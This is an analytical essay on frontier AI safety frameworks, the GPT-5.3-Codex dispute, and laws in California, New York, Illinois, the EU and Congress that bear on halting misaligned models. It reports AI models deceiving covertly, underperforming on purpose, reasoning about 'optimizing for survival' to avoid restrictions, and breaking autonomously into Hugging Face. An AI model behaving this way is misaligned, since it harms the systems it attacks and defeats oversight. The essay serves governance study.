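In *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation practices*, Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025) classified the framework's provisions by whether they demand, request, encourage, allow, discourage or refuse an action by OpenAI's chief executive, its Safety Advisory Group or its board. Their method comes from affordance theory, which studies the actions an object makes possible. In the theory's terms, a speed bump "demands" that drivers slow down, while a sign only "requests" it.

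The analysis found that the framework requests evaluation of only a small minority of AI risks, in a few of the 24 categories in a catalogue maintained at MIT, and requires none. The framework also allows the chief executive to reject or bypass the advisory group's recommendations. The analysis concludes that the framework doesn't guarantee any mitigation.

That conclusion depends partly on a very demanding standard. Coggins and colleagues point out that the framework is "materially nothing more than a PDF file", but this is true of every voluntary policy, however exact. The invented rule about false accounts would fail for the same reason if a company published it. Their finding about the chief executive is more useful, since OpenAI could have written that provision differently. They also report that Sam Altman co-leads the board committee that oversees his decisions, but their evidence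 is the 2024 announcement of the committee's creation, so this may be out of date. They do not classify OpenAI's promise to halt at Critical capability.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, by researchers at the non-profit SaferAI, scored 12 companies' frameworks from 0% to 100% on each of 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Firm promises earned more than phrases like "we may consider". Anthropic had the highest overall score at 34%, followed by OpenAI at 33%, and the median was 18%. A company that matched the best of the 12 on every criterion would have scored 54%, so much of the shortfall wasn't due to a lack of scientific knowledge.

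One criterion was whether a company had a clear policy to pause development if its safeguards fell short, and none scored more than half marks.

| Company | Score | Main weakness the researchers found |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 50% | No provision for withdrawing a deployed model |
| Anthropic (RSP 2.2) | 50% | Weaker language for deployment than for training |
| Meta | 50% | Covers only models that "uniquely enable" a threat |
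| xAI | 50% | "May temporarily" shut a system down |
| The other eight | 25% or less | No clear, binding commitment |

Scores were even lower for measures against loss of control, with a median of 6% and a high of 30% for OpenAI. Eight companies scored zero on specifying what those measures had to achieve.

The researchers acknowledge that the scores measure what a company has written down, not whether it keeps its promises or whether its thresholds are sensible. xAI's limit on lying was among the easiest rules for an outsider to check, yet xAI scored 16% overall. The paper also discloses that SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third.

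Anthropic's half marks for halting have been out of date since February 2026, when it dropped the pause commitment. Its overall score might not fall much if SaferAI rated it again, because halting is one of 65 criteria and the new Risk Reports could earn points on others. OpenAI's scores are more current, since it doesn't appear to have published a replacement for its April 2025 framework.

Other comparisons differ in scope and method. The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index uses 33 indicators in six domains and covers much more than the frameworks, including safety research. It rates Google DeepMind above Meta, whereas SaferAI put Meta one point ahead because Meta's written commitments were more explicit. METR's comparison of common elements describes the provisions for halting development but doesn't score them. A good overall grade is therefore weak evidence that a company would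 stop using a model that keeps failing alignment checks.

### The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute

OpenAI and one of its critics, the Midas Project, read the same provision differently after OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, in February 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) treats the model as High in cybersecurity, "activating the associated safeguards". The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had left out the safeguards against misalignment. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that OpenAI considered them unnecessary because the model lacked long-range autonomy.

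OpenAI and the Midas Project disagree about an ambiguity that Stein-Perlman noticed in 2025. In the framework's table, the column of required safeguards doesn't mention autonomy, but the risk column refers to cyber capability "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy. OpenAI takes that phrase to mean that the safeguard is required only when a model also has long-range autonomy. The Midas Project reads the safeguards column as written, without that condition.

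The critics' reading seems closer to the text, since none of the other safeguards in the column depends on a condition in the column beside it. OpenAI's reading has some support, because the danger that the safeguard addresses does depend on a model acting alone for a long time. A separate provision in the framework also suggests a misalignment report for any model that combines long-range autonomy with High capability, and this would be partly redundant if High cyber capability were enough. But it would still matter for models with High biological capability. OpenAI itself called the wording "ambiguous", though Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, wrote in an X post that Nolan quotes that it didn't look ambiguous to him. A company that finds its own safety rule ambiguous can follow the stricter reading until it has fixed the rule.

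OpenAI's evidence about autonomy was also thin. The company said that the model had not demonstrated long-range autonomy in proxy tests and that internal experts agreed, but acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy. In its system card, OpenAI wrote that the model's results in simulated networks suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy", but also reported that the model solved none of the challenges when the security firm Irregular tested its ability to plan and carry out multi-stage attacks.

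OpenAI treated the model as High in cybersecurity because it couldn't rule out that level, but treated it as lacking autonomy because the model hadn't demonstrated any. If OpenAI had applied the first standard to autonomy as well, the safeguards would have been required even under its own interpretation of the commitments.

Apollo Research's tests of a nearly final version make this harder to defend. Apollo reported low but non-zero rates of covert deception. The model sometimes deliberately underperformed on questions about its capabilities, and in some cases its reasoning referred to "optimizing for survival" by avoiding restrictions on its deployment. Its average sabotage score was 0.88 out of 1, compared with 0.75 for GPT-5.2, though Apollo had told it to sabotage and didn't test whether it could do so unnoticed. Apollo warned that such gains might weaken safety arguments based mainly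 on what a model can't do, and OpenAI had made that kind of argument for leaving out the safeguards.

Still, the dispute may have mattered less than either side suggested. OpenAI's framework accepts lack of autonomous capability as one of the claims that can support its misalignment safeguards. On the critics' reading, OpenAI might have met the requirement by making the same argument in a formal report, with evidence that the advisory group would have to assess. Releasing the model to customers would not by itself have broken the requirement, which concerns large-scale internal use.

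A California law that took effect in January 2026 requires large developers to follow their own published frameworks, so state authorities could potentially settle the dispute. The state attorney general's office would not confirm or deny that it was investigating, and it doesn't appear to have announced a finding since. OpenAI had used the system card both to explain how it interpreted the rule and to report on meeting it.

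### Whether OpenAI had passed its Critical line

The same problem returned in July, after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has*, asked outside experts whether those models had reached Critical capability. OpenAI had promised to halt development of models at that level until it had specified adequate safeguards.

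Calvin thought the more capable of the two models, which OpenAI had not released, looked "awfully like" it met the definition. Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, agreed on a plain reading, since the model had worked independently over a weekend and chained together several previously unknown flaws. But he thought OpenAI could argue otherwise, because the definition refers to exploits "of all severity levels" and it wasn't clear that the attack had included the most severe kind, such as one that gives an attacker deep control of an operating system.

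His doubt applies to only one of the two ways a model can meet the definition. The other is to devise and carry out a novel attack strategy against a hardened target, given only a high-level goal. That criterion doesn't mention severity, but OpenAI could still have argued that the strategy wasn't novel or that the systems weren't hardened, and the framework doesn't define "novel" or "hardened".

OpenAI didn't answer Nolan's questions about the Critical standard. A spokesperson called the incident unprecedented and said the company was reviewing it with external advisers, overseen by its Safety and Security Committee, and would publish a technical report. A careful review was reasonable, but the framework sets no deadline for deciding whether a model is Critical. If OpenAI has to halt only after it finds that a model is Critical, a slow review delays the halt. The framework addresses this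 period by also requiring additional safeguards during development for models forecast to reach Critical, but OpenAI makes the forecast.

Johnston also returned to the February dispute. The models had reportedly operated on their own for days, so they seemed to have the autonomy that GPT-5.3-Codex supposedly lacked. If so, OpenAI's own narrower reading required safeguards against misalignment, and he wanted to know where they were. OpenAI's statement to Nolan didn't address this.

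OpenAI announced in August that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra. That did not settle the matter, because Astra wasn't one of the models that had carried out the attack.

### The case against precise rules

Defenders of looser wording argue that precise tests quickly go out of date. GPT-5.3-Codex passed the thresholds on all three of OpenAI's main cyber benchmarks, but OpenAI still couldn't establish that the model had High capability, because the tests were easier than attacks on well-defended systems. Gallagher cites Dean Ball, who thinks the lack of prescriptive rules in California's law is arguably a strength because the technology is changing too fast for policymakers to define the best standards.

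This is a good objection to fixed capability tests, but a weaker one to rules about conduct. As models improve, a hacking test score that once signalled danger becomes ordinary. A limit of one lie in 1,000 tasks doesn't become obsolete in that way. But models may learn to recognise the tasks, so a company would need to keep replacing them while holding the limit fixed.

Another reply is that rigid rules tempt companies to bend them. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite of Anthropic's policy, says the old one created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", though he doesn't believe this led Anthropic to make unreasonable judgements. GovAI similarly argues that if Anthropic had kept its pause commitment and relied on the exception for reckless competitors, it would have had an incentive to describe its added risk as small even when it wasn't.

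xAI's limit on lying is a real test of this reply. A week after the company set the limit at half of cases on the MASK benchmark, according to Gallagher, it released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9%. xAI's explanation was that the limit didn't apply to a model designed for coding. It later released Grok 4.1 Thinking, which scored 49%.

A precise rule didn't make xAI hold back the model, but anyone could see within a week that the score was over the limit, and xAI had to defend an exemption in public. In the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute, by contrast, the two sides couldn't agree on whether the rule applied. Precision is valuable even when it doesn't prevent a breach, because it makes the breach easier to see. Developers may also aim just below a limit, and the 49% result is consistent with that, although one score isn't enough to establish that xAI did so.

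Defenders also argue that public goals and reports put pressure on a company even when they don't bind it. Anthropic has written that missing its published safety goals would "reflect poorly" on it. Sam Bowman, an Anthropic researcher whom Mowshowitz quotes, thinks the new commitments still "have some heft" because they make risks and safeguards easier to verify. GovAI came to view the rewrite more favourably for similar reasons, though it thinks Anthropic is still largely "grading its own homework".

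The evidence for this pressure is mixed. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* describes a study that found that companies had kept earlier voluntary commitments inconsistently. They did best on measures such as watermarking AI-generated content and worst on securing model weights. Perhaps public pressure works better on measures that outsiders can see.

The July dispute is more encouraging, since Calvin and Johnston could ask a pointed question only because OpenAI had published its definition. Thirteen days after Nolan's article, OpenAI applied the same definition to Astra and slowed its work. The company attributed the slowdown to new test results, which may have been the whole reason. But without a published definition, OpenAI would have had less to explain if it had not slowed down.

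### What a checkable clause would contain

The invented rule from earlier, which allows a model five false accounts in 500 tasks, is precise but easy to defeat by trying again. A model that gives false accounts exactly 1% of the time would pass a single test about 62% of the time. If the company could test three versions with that same rate, at least one would pass about 94% of the time. A clause on repeated failure has to become stricter as the failures accumulate. One version might read:

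> Before the company uses any model widely or releases it, an outside tester gives the model 500 new tasks and decides whether the model's account of each is false. The first version may give at most one false account. Later versions must give none, and must also pass a different test that nobody has used to train or select models. An inconclusive result counts as a failure. After three failures, the company abandons the training recipe. The company publishes every result within 30 days, with the number of versions tested. Any change to this rule applies only to models whose training has not yet begun.

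With these limits, there is only about a 5% chance that any of three versions, each with a 1% rate, would pass the first kind of test. The second test is included because retraining may have taught the model to pass the first.

The numbers define the standard and the level of assurance, and the tester makes the judgement instead of the company. The words "any model" rule out the exemption that xAI claimed for coding, but "uses widely" would need to specify a number of staff or tasks to prevent another dispute like the one over GPT-5.3-Codex. The last sentence allows the company to improve the rule, but not to relax it for a model that has just failed. Publishing the number of versions would help readers judge how much weight to give a pass.

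The rule would sometimes stop models that are nearly always honest. A model that gives a false account once in 1,000 tasks would fail the first test about 9% of the time and each later test of the same length about 39% of the time. Longer tests with proportionate limits would reduce these mistakes. A company might reasonably choose other numbers, as long as it chose them before seeing the results.

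The tester would still have to judge when an incomplete account becomes a false one, and the company would probably be paying the tester. A model that recognised both tests could pass them and deceive people later. If the company ignored a failure, the published results would show that it had broken its rule, but they wouldn't give anyone outside the company the power to stop it.

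## Where law makes a stop binding

A legislature can help make a stop binding by making it illegal for a company to break its own safety rules. California has done this, and New York and Illinois have passed similar laws whose main duties take effect later. None of the three laws requires a developer to stop because a model has failed an alignment check, or lets an official order a stop for that reason. The European Union's rules go further, but mainly for models that reach its market.

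### California's duty to follow a framework

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) puts most of its duties on companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. These companies must write, publish, implement and comply with a framework for managing catastrophic risk.

The framework must describe the company's approach to ten subjects, including capability thresholds, outside assessments, the review of safeguards before a model is released or used extensively inside the company, and the risks of internal use, such as a model getting around oversight. But under the Act, the company decides the substance of its approach. If its framework requires a halt after three failed alignment checks, the company breaks the law by continuing after the third, whereas if it promises only to "strongly consider" a halt, it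 can consider one, continue, and still comply.

An analysis for the California Assembly described this approach as "very light-touch" and much narrower than SB 1047, a 2024 bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed. A draft the Assembly considered would have required annual outside audits of developers from 2030, but the final Act does not require them.

The catastrophic risks covered by the Act include a model evading the control of its developer or user and contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. A developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. Such incidents include a model deceiving its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

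That definition excludes deception in an evaluation designed to elicit it. The exclusion is sensible, because otherwise a developer that tested its models harder would have more incidents to report. But a model could then deceive its overseers in every such test without the developer having to report an incident. The developer would have to report similar conduct in everyday internal use if it added enough risk, but the developer is the first to judge whether it did. The public wouldn't see the report, because the Act exempts these reports from the state's public records law.

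A company may also amend its framework without anyone's approval. Suppose its limit is five false accounts in 500 tasks, and its latest model gives nine. The company could raise the limit to ten and start using the model internally the next day. It would have 30 days from the change to publish the new framework with a justification. To release the model, it would also have to publish a summary of its risk assessments by the time of release. For internal use, it sends the state a confidential summary every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses.

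The Act forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, or about whether a large developer is following its framework, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. A company can therefore weaken a stop condition openly, but it can't ignore the condition and claim to have followed it.

Only the Attorney General can sue for a breach of these duties, and the penalty is at most $1 million per violation. For the smallest company the Act covers, that is 0.2% of a year's revenue. The Act has no rule for counting violations, so 100 days of forbidden use might lead to one penalty or to many. It provides for injunctions (court orders to do or stop doing something) only to protect employees from retaliation. But it leaves remedies under other laws intact, so a court might be able to order a stop under one of those.

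The Act's protection for employees may prove to be one of its more useful parts. It covers staff responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents, who may well know how many versions of a model failed before one passed. They can go to the Attorney General if they have reasonable cause to believe the company has violated the Act.

### Anthropic's second framework

Anthropic wrote a Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53, separate from its RSP. Nathan Calvin of Encode, quoted by Mowshowitz, calls the framework a weaker alternative that contains "no binding provisions whatsoever on internal deployments". Amodei replied to Calvin, and Mowshowitz reads the reply as defending both the framework and the changes to the RSP as necessary for flexibility. In a later piece, Mowshowitz takes the two documents as evidence that Anthropic will make one submission for the law and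 a different one "for real".

The criticism matters because misalignment may do the most damage inside an AI company. SB 53 requires a company's framework to describe how it manages the risk from internal use, but the framework could probably do that without promising to withhold a model from staff. The Act penalises a company for failing to comply with "its own frontier AI framework". If that means only the compliance document, Anthropic could break an RSP promise to delay work without incurring that penalty.

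The Attorney General could reply that the Act defines a framework as documented protocols to manage, assess and mitigate catastrophic risks, and that the RSP seems to fit that description too. The ban on misleading statements also covers anything a developer says about how it manages catastrophic risk, in any document. If Anthropic claimed to have followed the RSP when it hadn't, the claim itself might break the law.

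No court appears to have ruled on any of this. The Attorney General doesn't appear to have announced a penalty under SB 53 or a finding on the Midas Project's allegation about GPT-5.3-Codex.

### New York's lost ban, and audits in Illinois

New York's legislature passed a much stronger bill in June 2025. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), known as the RAISE Act, barred large developers from deploying a frontier model "if doing so would create an unreasonable risk" of critical harm. Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage. It could result from a model acting, without meaningful human intervention, in a way that would be a serious crime if a person did it.

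The bill defined "deploy" to include using a model, except to train, develop or evaluate it or to comply with the law, so a company whose engineers used an unreleased model for ordinary office work would probably have been deploying it. The Attorney General could have sought an injunction and penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

"Unreasonable risk" is no more precise than OpenAI's "sufficiently minimize", but a court would have interpreted it, and the company couldn't have changed it. If a model had failed three alignment checks, the Attorney General could have used the failures as evidence. The state would still have had to connect those failures to harm on that scale. That would have been hard for a model that told small lies about its work and easier for one that broke into other companies' systems.

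New York dropped the ban when it amended the Act. Andrews reports in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* that Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act in December 2025 after negotiating changes, which followed pressure from the technology industry. She signed the amending bill on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) replaced the original article with a text close to California's. The new text defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, drops the injunction clause, and sets maximum penalties of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

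The new text takes effect on 1 January 2027. One sentence in it forbids a large developer to "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model if the company hasn't filed a disclosure statement or paid its share of the regulator's costs. The statement covers details such as addresses and major shareholders. A company that fails to file it faces a penalty of $1,000 a day.

New York's law improves on California's in some respects. Developers must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, and a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services can write rules, including further reporting requirements. The office could perhaps require companies to disclose how many versions of a model failed a check, but the law gives it no power to halt work on the model.

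Illinois became the first state to require independent audits of large AI developers when Governor JB Pritzker signed the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* on 6 July 2026, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The Illinois General Assembly's Act requires these developers to follow a published framework from 1 January 2028 and hire an auditor every year.

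The auditor and the developer can't have a financial interest in each other, and the developer can't make payment depend on the result. The auditor gets the unredacted versions of published documents and any other material it reasonably needs. In its report, the auditor must state whether the developer has substantially complied, explain any material deviation, and assess the developer's internal controls. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy.

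An auditor with that access could discover that a company had skipped a stop its own framework required, which outsiders would otherwise learn only if someone leaked it or the company admitted it. But the audit covers only compliance, so if the framework allowed unlimited retraining, an auditor could watch a company test its twentieth version and still report that it had obeyed the law. The penalties match New York's, and only the Attorney General can seek them. The Act doesn't give the auditor or the state the power to order a stop.

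### The European Union's rules

The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, and to assess and mitigate systemic risks, meaning large-scale risks to health, safety, fundamental rights or society. The EU presumes that a model is in this group if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. The Safety and Security chapter of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, sets out how to judge whether a risk is acceptable, which the Act does not. Signing the Code is voluntary, but a provider that doesn't sign must show in some other way that it complies with the Act. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed the whole Code, xAI signed only this chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

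The chapter names loss of control as one of four systemic risks that every signatory must assess, and it lists misalignment, deception and resistance to modification among the possible sources. Signatories must decide in advance how to judge whether each risk is acceptable, and must leave a safety margin. They may go ahead with developing, releasing or using a model only if they find its risks acceptable. Otherwise they must restrict, withhold or withdraw the model as necessary, add safeguards, and reassess the risks before proceeding.

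This is the closest thing in law to a stop condition for a misaligned model. It covers development as well as release, and it puts the burden of proof on the developer, because an inconclusive assessment doesn't count as a finding that the risk is acceptable. Its weakness is that signatories set their own criteria. These are usually tiers defined by capability, and they may include propensities but don't have to. A signatory could therefore conclude that a model that keeps lying in tests poses an acceptable risk because it isn't yet capable of much harm.

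The chapter also lets a signatory do less testing if its model is similarly safe to, or safer than, a reference model. The reference model must have gone through the Code's own assessment process or have been on the market before the chapter came out. The signatory must also have good visibility into how the reference model works and no reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable. Developers seldom have such visibility into a rival's model, so in practice they will mostly compare new models with their own earlier ones. This differs from a competitor clause because a reckless rival's model doesn't qualify as a reference. The danger is that a company develops a series of models, each similar to the last, and fully tests none of them.

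The Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. Its AI Office can demand documents and evaluate a model itself. The Commission can then require the provider to add safeguards, restrict the model's availability, or withdraw or recall it. It may first open a structured dialogue with the provider and make any commitments the provider offers binding. A provider that refuses to comply faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

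These powers concern the European market, so if a company withdrew a model from Europe but kept using it for research in California, the Commission might have little power over that use. The Code's rule against proceeding with development may also be hard to enforce on a model that is never released, because the Act largely exempts research and development before a model reaches the market.

The table compares what each law requires after a failed alignment check and what a breach could cost a hypothetical company with $50 billion in annual revenue.

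| Law | Must the developer stop? | Who can order a stop under it? | Maximum penalty for a first violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Only if its framework requires it | Nobody | $1 million |
| New York, 2025 bill (replaced) | If deployment would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm | A court | $10 million |
| New York, as amended | Only if its framework requires it | Nobody | $1 million |
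| Illinois, from 2028 | Only if its framework requires it | Nobody | $1 million |
| EU AI Act and Code | Signatories must, unless they find the risk acceptable | The Commission, for the EU market | $1.5 billion |

A company with that revenue earns $1 million about every ten minutes. A state fine alone is unlikely to outweigh the cost of delaying a model for a month, though the publicity of a lawsuit could still matter. The Commission doesn't appear to have fined a developer or restricted a model under its new powers as of the end of November 2026.

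### The White House accord, investors and the courts

The federal government has so far relied on companies to keep their word. On 29 September 2026, Donald Trump and the heads of six companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the Associated Press, it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Trump called it "morally binding", but it is voluntary, like the Seoul commitments of 2024, and nobody can enforce it in court.

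Anthropic's stock market listing exposed it to liability under the US Securities Act of 1933. Investors can sue a company over a materially false or misleading statement in the registration documents for its shares, without showing that it meant to deceive them. This is stricter than SB 53, which excuses reasonable statements made in good faith. The usual legal protection for forecasts also doesn't apply to an initial public offering.

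Opinions are harder to challenge. Since the Supreme Court's *Omnicare* decision in 2015, investors have generally had to show that the company didn't believe its stated opinion, or that the opinion was misleading because the company left out facts. Anthropic's determination that it had met its automated-research threshold rests partly on expectations, so a court might treat much of it as opinion. Amodei's later promise to stop if AI couldn't be built safely wasn't in the prospectus, so an investor suing over it would normally have to prove intent or recklessness.

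Securities law also protects investors' money rather than the public's safety. If the share price never falls, investors have no loss to recover. Anthropic could meet its duty by disclosing, accurately and prominently, that it planned to keep training a model that had failed every alignment check. The duty to disclose still has some value, because a company that must tell investors the truth about its safety failures will find it harder to tell everyone else something different.

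A court order would be much more direct. Florida has asked for an injunction against OpenAI, and a company that disobeys an injunction can be held in contempt of court. Existing law can therefore lead to a stop without reference to a safety framework. But a state has to persuade a judge that the company is breaking the law and that the order it wants fits the violation. A failed alignment check isn't illegal in itself, so this route works better once a model has already hurt someone.

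### Proposals for a power to stop training

The Frontier Act, which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in Congress in July 2026, would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development if its actions presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reports that the government could impose civil or criminal penalties on a company that didn't comply. The bill would also create an under secretary who could license independent organisations to assess developers.

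"Imminent" is a hard standard to meet for alignment failures. A model that has failed three checks may be dangerous in a year, after more training and with more access, but its developer could plausibly argue that nothing catastrophic is about to happen. The power to stop a company would also belong to a member of the president's cabinet, who might never use it. In September, Trump called the claim that AI will take over and destroy the world a "hoax."

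The AI Kill Switch Act, from Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, would require developers to maintain ways of suspending or shutting down advanced systems, but it would not settle when developers must use them. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill to permanently ban developing or deploying "superintelligence", which they define partly as systems that match or exceed human cognitive performance. The ban would depend on a system's capability, so it would apply even to a perfectly aligned system that met the definition.

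Amodei's essay of 30 November contains the proposal most relevant to alignment checks. Companies would have to assess alignment, monitoring and security before they began training a new frontier model or using it internally. Government agencies or licensed third parties would test the models, and regulators could block a release, internal use or training if they judged the risk unacceptable, as Mathur reports. Amodei says he called in June for a government power to block releases. The November proposal would extend that power to training and internal use.

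He also proposes that a significantly more capable model should wait 60 to 90 days before it contributes to research on its successors. Anthropic's trial period is 14 days. Another rule would prevent companies from training or deploying models beyond set capability thresholds unless safety and security had improved to match.

Under this scheme, a company whose third version had just failed would no longer decide alone whether to use it. "Unacceptable" is as vague as anything in the frameworks, but the company's executives wouldn't be interpreting it. Mowshowitz supports the risk assessments but asks who would decide what they must contain and whether they were good enough. He doubts that anyone could specify a report that xAI or Meta couldn't easily game. To meet his objection, the assessments would probably need to include the records of failed versions and a test that the regulator chose.

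Some of Amodei's critics think this kind of regulation can't be enough. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* acknowledges that his plan is more detailed than those of OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and xAI, but reports that experts think it would not stop the most dangerous advances. Casar responded that "we must ban AI too powerful for humans to control". The two positions differ most over a model that passes its alignment checks. They may be closer on one that repeatedly fails, since a regulator that took Amodei's rules seriously would refuse to let the company continue.

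### Whether federal law would replace state law

A federal law could also override, or pre-empt, duties that states have already imposed. In 2025 Republicans tried to block states from regulating AI for ten years. Amodei opposed this as "far too blunt an instrument" and argued for a national transparency standard, according to CNA's *Anthropic CEO says proposed 10-year ban on state AI regulation 'too blunt'*.

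Anthropic's position looked less clear in the autumn of 2026, after someone leaked a draft bill that it had shared with Congress. Mowshowitz describes the draft as a variation on the Frontier Act, stronger in some ways and weaker in others. Calvin objected that it would override significant parts of state law, and that its wording seemed intended to prevent states from blocking dangerous deployments. He also thought it set an enormously high bar for the federal government to block a model. Mowshowitz wasn't convinced that the draft was better than no bill, because it would have displaced so much state law. Amodei accepted that Anthropic could have handled the matter better.

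In his November essay, Amodei writes that a federal bill should be "primarily" a floor and that states should be free to go further "in most areas". He also wants AI companies to remain liable for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care, even if they have complied with the new rules. Both points improve on the draft as Calvin described it. But under the "most areas" wording, Congress could still give the federal government sole authority to block a model, which is where states' freedom to go further matters most for a stop condition.

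SB 53 stops applying wherever federal law pre-empts it. If Congress overrode the state laws and allowed intervention only when a catastrophe was imminent, a developer might no longer be legally required to follow even its own framework. Congress doesn't appear to have passed any of these bills by the end of November 2026. When WLRN surveyed the bills in mid-September, the House had one working week left before a break that lasted until after the midterm elections, and Speaker Mike Johnson had said that AI legislation couldn't be rushed.
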